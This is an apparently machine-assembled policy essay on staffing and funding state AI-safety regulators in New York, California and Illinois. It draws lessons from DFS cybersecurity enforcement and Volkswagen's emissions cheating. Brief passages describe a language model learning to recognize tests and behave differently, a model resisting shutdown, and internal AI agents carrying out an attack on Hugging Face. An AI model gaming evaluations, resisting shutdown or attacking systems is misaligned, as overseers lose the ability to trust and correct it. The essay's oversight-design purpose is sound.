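New York and Illinois have a better way to pay for specialists than California does, because they charge large frontier developers for the cost of oversight. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) already has experience with this kind of billing, since it charges banks and insurers for most of the cost of supervising them. Legislators still have to authorize the spending.

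If the DFS office spent $2 million a year and divided the cost equally among six developers, each would pay about $333,000. That is less than 0.07 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. A developer can't reduce its bill by finding a friendlier regulator, so these payments threaten independence less than the fees a company pays an auditor it chooses.

Which costs the charge can cover may be open to dispute. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written before Governor Hochul signed the final text, describes it as covering the cost of "administering the disclosure obligations". A developer might argue that this covers keeping the register of companies but not a model evaluator's salary. DFS could avoid an early dispute by stating in a rule which costs it will pass on.

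An April 2024 version of SB 1047, reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, published summaries of its findings and charged developers fees. SB 53 has neither the division nor the fees, so Cal OES must compete for money from the state's general fund every year.

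### What the DFS office could do with its rules

The most useful rules that the DFS office could write would spare officials from having to make difficult technical judgments later.

The office could start with the requirement that a safety framework describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject. To meet this standard for a capability threshold, a rule might require the developer to name the test, the score that triggers action and the person who decides. The developer could still choose its own test and score, but officials could check its compliance by reading the framework.

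DFS could also require a company, by rule, to preserve logs, transcripts and model versions from the moment it suspects a reportable incident, and to send a fuller account within perhaps 30 days. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws make developers report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, never saw the agents' early messages, because OpenAI had replaced the server that held them.

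The office has limited power to add requirements. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state agency's smoking rules because the agency had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. A rule requiring yearly outside audits would be easy to challenge on the same ground, since legislators removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act. Rules about record-keeping or the contents of a required document would be easier to defend.

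New York also normally gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. Unless DFS uses its emergency powers, a rule it proposes after early December can't be final when the act takes effect.

### How DFS enforces its cybersecurity rule

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DFS has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. DFS's 2017 cybersecurity rule applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies. Each company must assess its own risks, maintain a security program to address them, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Every year, its top executive and head of security must sign a statement that the company materially complied or an acknowledgment that it didn't. The company must keep the supporting records for five years.

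DFS examiners check these statements by reading records, questioning staff and asking for proof, rather than by hacking into thousands of companies. During a 2020 examination, they discovered that the mortgage lender Residential Mortgage Services had not reported a break-in to an employee's email account that had happened more than a year earlier. The company had also certified that it complied with the rule. In 2021, it agreed to pay $1.5 million.

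The case is encouraging for AI regulators because the examiners found an incident that the company never reported. The signed statement also gave DFS a violation that was simpler to prove than poor security. If the office required frontier developers to sign a similar statement about their safety frameworks, executives would have a personal reason to ask whether their company had run the promised tests. A false statement would probably violate the RAISE Act's ban on misleading the public about compliance, and a company that signed without checking would struggle to argue that its claim was reasonable.

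But DFS has more power over a bank than over an AI company. Banks and insurers need a license, and the law lets examiners inspect their books. A frontier developer only has to file a disclosure statement, and the RAISE Act doesn't clearly give the new office a right to examine the developer. The attorney general can issue a subpoena, but that is slower and more hostile than a routine visit.

The cybersecurity rule also contains definite requirements that an examiner can check, such as whether a company makes its staff use a second form of identification to log in. An examiner at a frontier developer could confirm that a test of long-range autonomy took place, but would need different training to judge its quality.

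### What Volkswagen shows about having a laboratory

The California Air Resources Board could test cars in its own laboratory, and manufacturers needed its approval to sell a new model in the state. Volkswagen still deceived it for years, using software in its diesel cars that recognized the pattern of a laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test.

Outside researchers found the problem. In 2013 a West Virginia University team, commissioned by the research nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had passed when the team tested them in the board's laboratory.

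The researchers couldn't prove why this had happened or force Volkswagen to explain it, but the board could do both. Its engineers designed new tests, challenged the company's explanations, and retested cars after a recall that was supposed to fix them. When the emissions were still too high, California and federal regulators refused to approve the next year's diesel models until Volkswagen explained why. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had cheated.

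Having a laboratory therefore did not guarantee that the state would catch deception, but once outsiders had found a suspicious result, the state needed its own engineers to build a case from it. An AI regulator likewise has reason to employ a few people who can follow up on outside findings, even if it can't afford to test every model.

| | Cybersecurity in New York | Car emissions in California | Frontier AI |
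|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Required controls, plus the company's own risk assessment | Numerical limits | Mostly the company's own framework |
| What officials can check themselves | Records and security settings | Emissions from any car on sale | Public documents and the behavior of released models |
| Right to inspect the company | Broad, under licensing laws | Broad, as part of approving new cars | No routine right; subpoenas in an investigation |
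| Main threat | Penalties and loss of a license | Refusal to approve a car | Penalties and court orders |

The comparison with AI is weakest for unreleased models. A university can pay to use a released model, much as anyone can rent a diesel car, but nobody outside OpenAI could have bought access to the internal models that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The West Virginia team also had a legal limit to compare its measurements with, but no state has set one for a model's autonomy or tendency to deceive. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that cheated, whereas a language model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. A state laboratory could therefore get a falsely reassuring result even from an honest developer.

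### What the Carnegie report advises

Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risks for years. They want officials to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. They also advise California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which suggests they don't expect state employees to do all the checking.

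Their longer-term concern is AI that fully automates AI research. They think California will have to prepare for this, even though SB 53 can't be the state's final answer. Such automation would make quarterly summaries of internal use more important, because a model could improve greatly inside a company before the public saw anything.

Under SB 53, Cal OES can check some of what companies claim about risks and their safety practices against the reports it receives, but only if it has staff who know what those reports should contain. The law has been described as empowering government bodies to verify such claims, which overstates what it currently allows.

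### What five people could do

A small team could read everything that developers must publish or submit. Suppose that six large developers each release eight new or substantially modified models a year, submit four summaries of internal use and update their framework once. The team would receive 78 documents a year, made up of 48 transparency reports, 24 summaries and 6 frameworks. If each takes two days to read closely and compare with the company's earlier promises, the work takes 156 days, which is less than one person's working year. The team could write to the company about each missing risk tier or changed definition while its staff still remembered the reasons.

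The other members would have time to question people. In Illinois, one of them could ask an auditor how they chose which decisions to examine, whether the company had steered them away from any, and what they would have done with another month. An auditor who had done careful work could answer easily. If the auditor couldn't explain why a failed test didn't matter, the official could notice that without repeating the audit.

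After receiving an incident report, the team would have to decide within hours how urgent the danger was. Over the following days, it could work out whether the event met the statutory definition and which records would settle the question.

The team's most valuable work might be hiring outside evaluators well. The contract should specify access to the right version of the model and freedom to report unfavorable findings. It should also include repeat visits and a check for missing records, both of which Wijk and colleagues turned out to need at OpenAI.

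Cal OES has had trouble managing technical contractors before. In 2019 it began replacing California's emergency call system, expecting to finish by 2022. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review reports that the state has since spent $456.6 million and that the agency now expects to finish in 2030. Cal OES paused the work in late 2024 after call centers reported lost or misdirected calls, and it has concluded that using several regional contractors made faults harder to fix. The committee's staff add that the agency's earlier progress reports left out or understated serious problems. Buying a model evaluation is a much smaller job, but an agency can make the same mistake by relying on a contractor whose work nobody on its staff can check.

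### What the team would cost

The rough estimate below uses the top of the publicly advertised salary ranges for the science adviser and two Cal OES jobs. The maximum for the *Assistant Director, Hazard Mitigation* is $177,660 a year. The maximum for the *Program Manager I, Office of Emergency Services* is $10,242, apparently per month, which would be $122,904 a year.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
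|---|---|---|
| Lead science adviser | 1 × $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Specialists in model evaluation and security | 2 × $177,660 | $355,320 |
| Analysts | 2 × $122,904 | $245,808 |
| Benefits and overhead | Assumed to be half of pay | $410,564 |
| Outside experts and paid access to models | Assumed | $500,000 |
| Total | | About $1.7 million |

Cal OES's request works out to $309,000 per position, which is higher than the table implies. At that rate, five people would cost about $1.5 million. The whole team would cost about $2 million, roughly a fifth of CAISI's $10 million budget and 2 or 3 percent of the funding for Britain's AI Security Institute.

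Newsom asked for a total of $2.8 million for Cal OES and the Justice Department, which is more than the team would cost. California could therefore afford the team if the agencies gave some of those ten positions to technical specialists, though the attorney general would reasonably object to losing many lawyers in the middle of a major lawsuit.

Five people would not be enough if the state went beyond requiring disclosure, which it may soon do. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he vetoed in 2024. In November his office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A small team could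 watch a company demonstrate that it can shut down a model. But the state would need evaluators with time, computing power and access to the model to judge whether the method would work if the model resisted shutdown.

### Can a state compete for the staff?

The usual objection, that a state can't match what AI companies pay, is true, and civil service rules make the problem worse. According to the program manager's advertisement, people new to state employment start at the bottom of the range, at $98,760 a year. A frontier developer can offer an experienced engineer several times that, much of it in shares.

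Governments have hired good technical staff despite offering lower pay. The British institute recruited senior researchers who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it couldn't match their former pay. Some specialists want to do public work for a few years, and a state needs only a handful of them. The California Council on Science and Technology's arrangement helps because it can pay more than the usual scale and may let advisers keep ties to their current institutions.

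Under that arrangement, the post is guaranteed for only about a year, while the Justice Department expects even a gambling case to last three, so the adviser who understood the evidence at the start might be gone by the trial. Cal OES could reduce the damage by pairing each adviser with a permanent analyst who keeps the files and learns the subject. The council also wants someone who has trained and deployed frontier models, and many such people own shares in a company that the state regulates. Cal OES should require advisers to sell those shares or stay out of matters that involve the company, and it shouldn't borrow anyone who currently works for a frontier developer.

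### Would three states do the same work three times?

If California, New York and Illinois each built a team, together they would spend up to $6 million a year, more than half of CAISI's budget. They would read many of the same documents and compete for the same candidates.

Through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, state insurance regulators have long shared an office that assesses insurers' investments, so each state doesn't need its own analysts for every bond. The three AI regulators could likewise share two or three model evaluators and divide the review of public documents among their own staff. Sharing would be easier because the three laws are worded similarly, so one expert's comparison of a company's conduct with its framework would be relevant in all three states.

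The main obstacle to sharing evaluators between states is secrecy, because California and Illinois restrict access to developers' confidential summaries more tightly than New York does. A shared evaluator might be able to read a summary in New York but not discuss the corresponding California summary with a colleague in Sacramento. Until legislators change this, the states could share lists of experts, template contracts and methods for checking audits, since these contain no company secrets.

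Some duplication of technical staff across states is worth funding. Under New York City's hiring law, the State Comptroller's staff caught problems that the city's agency had missed at the same companies. If the three states shared a single office, they would have no second office to catch what it missed.
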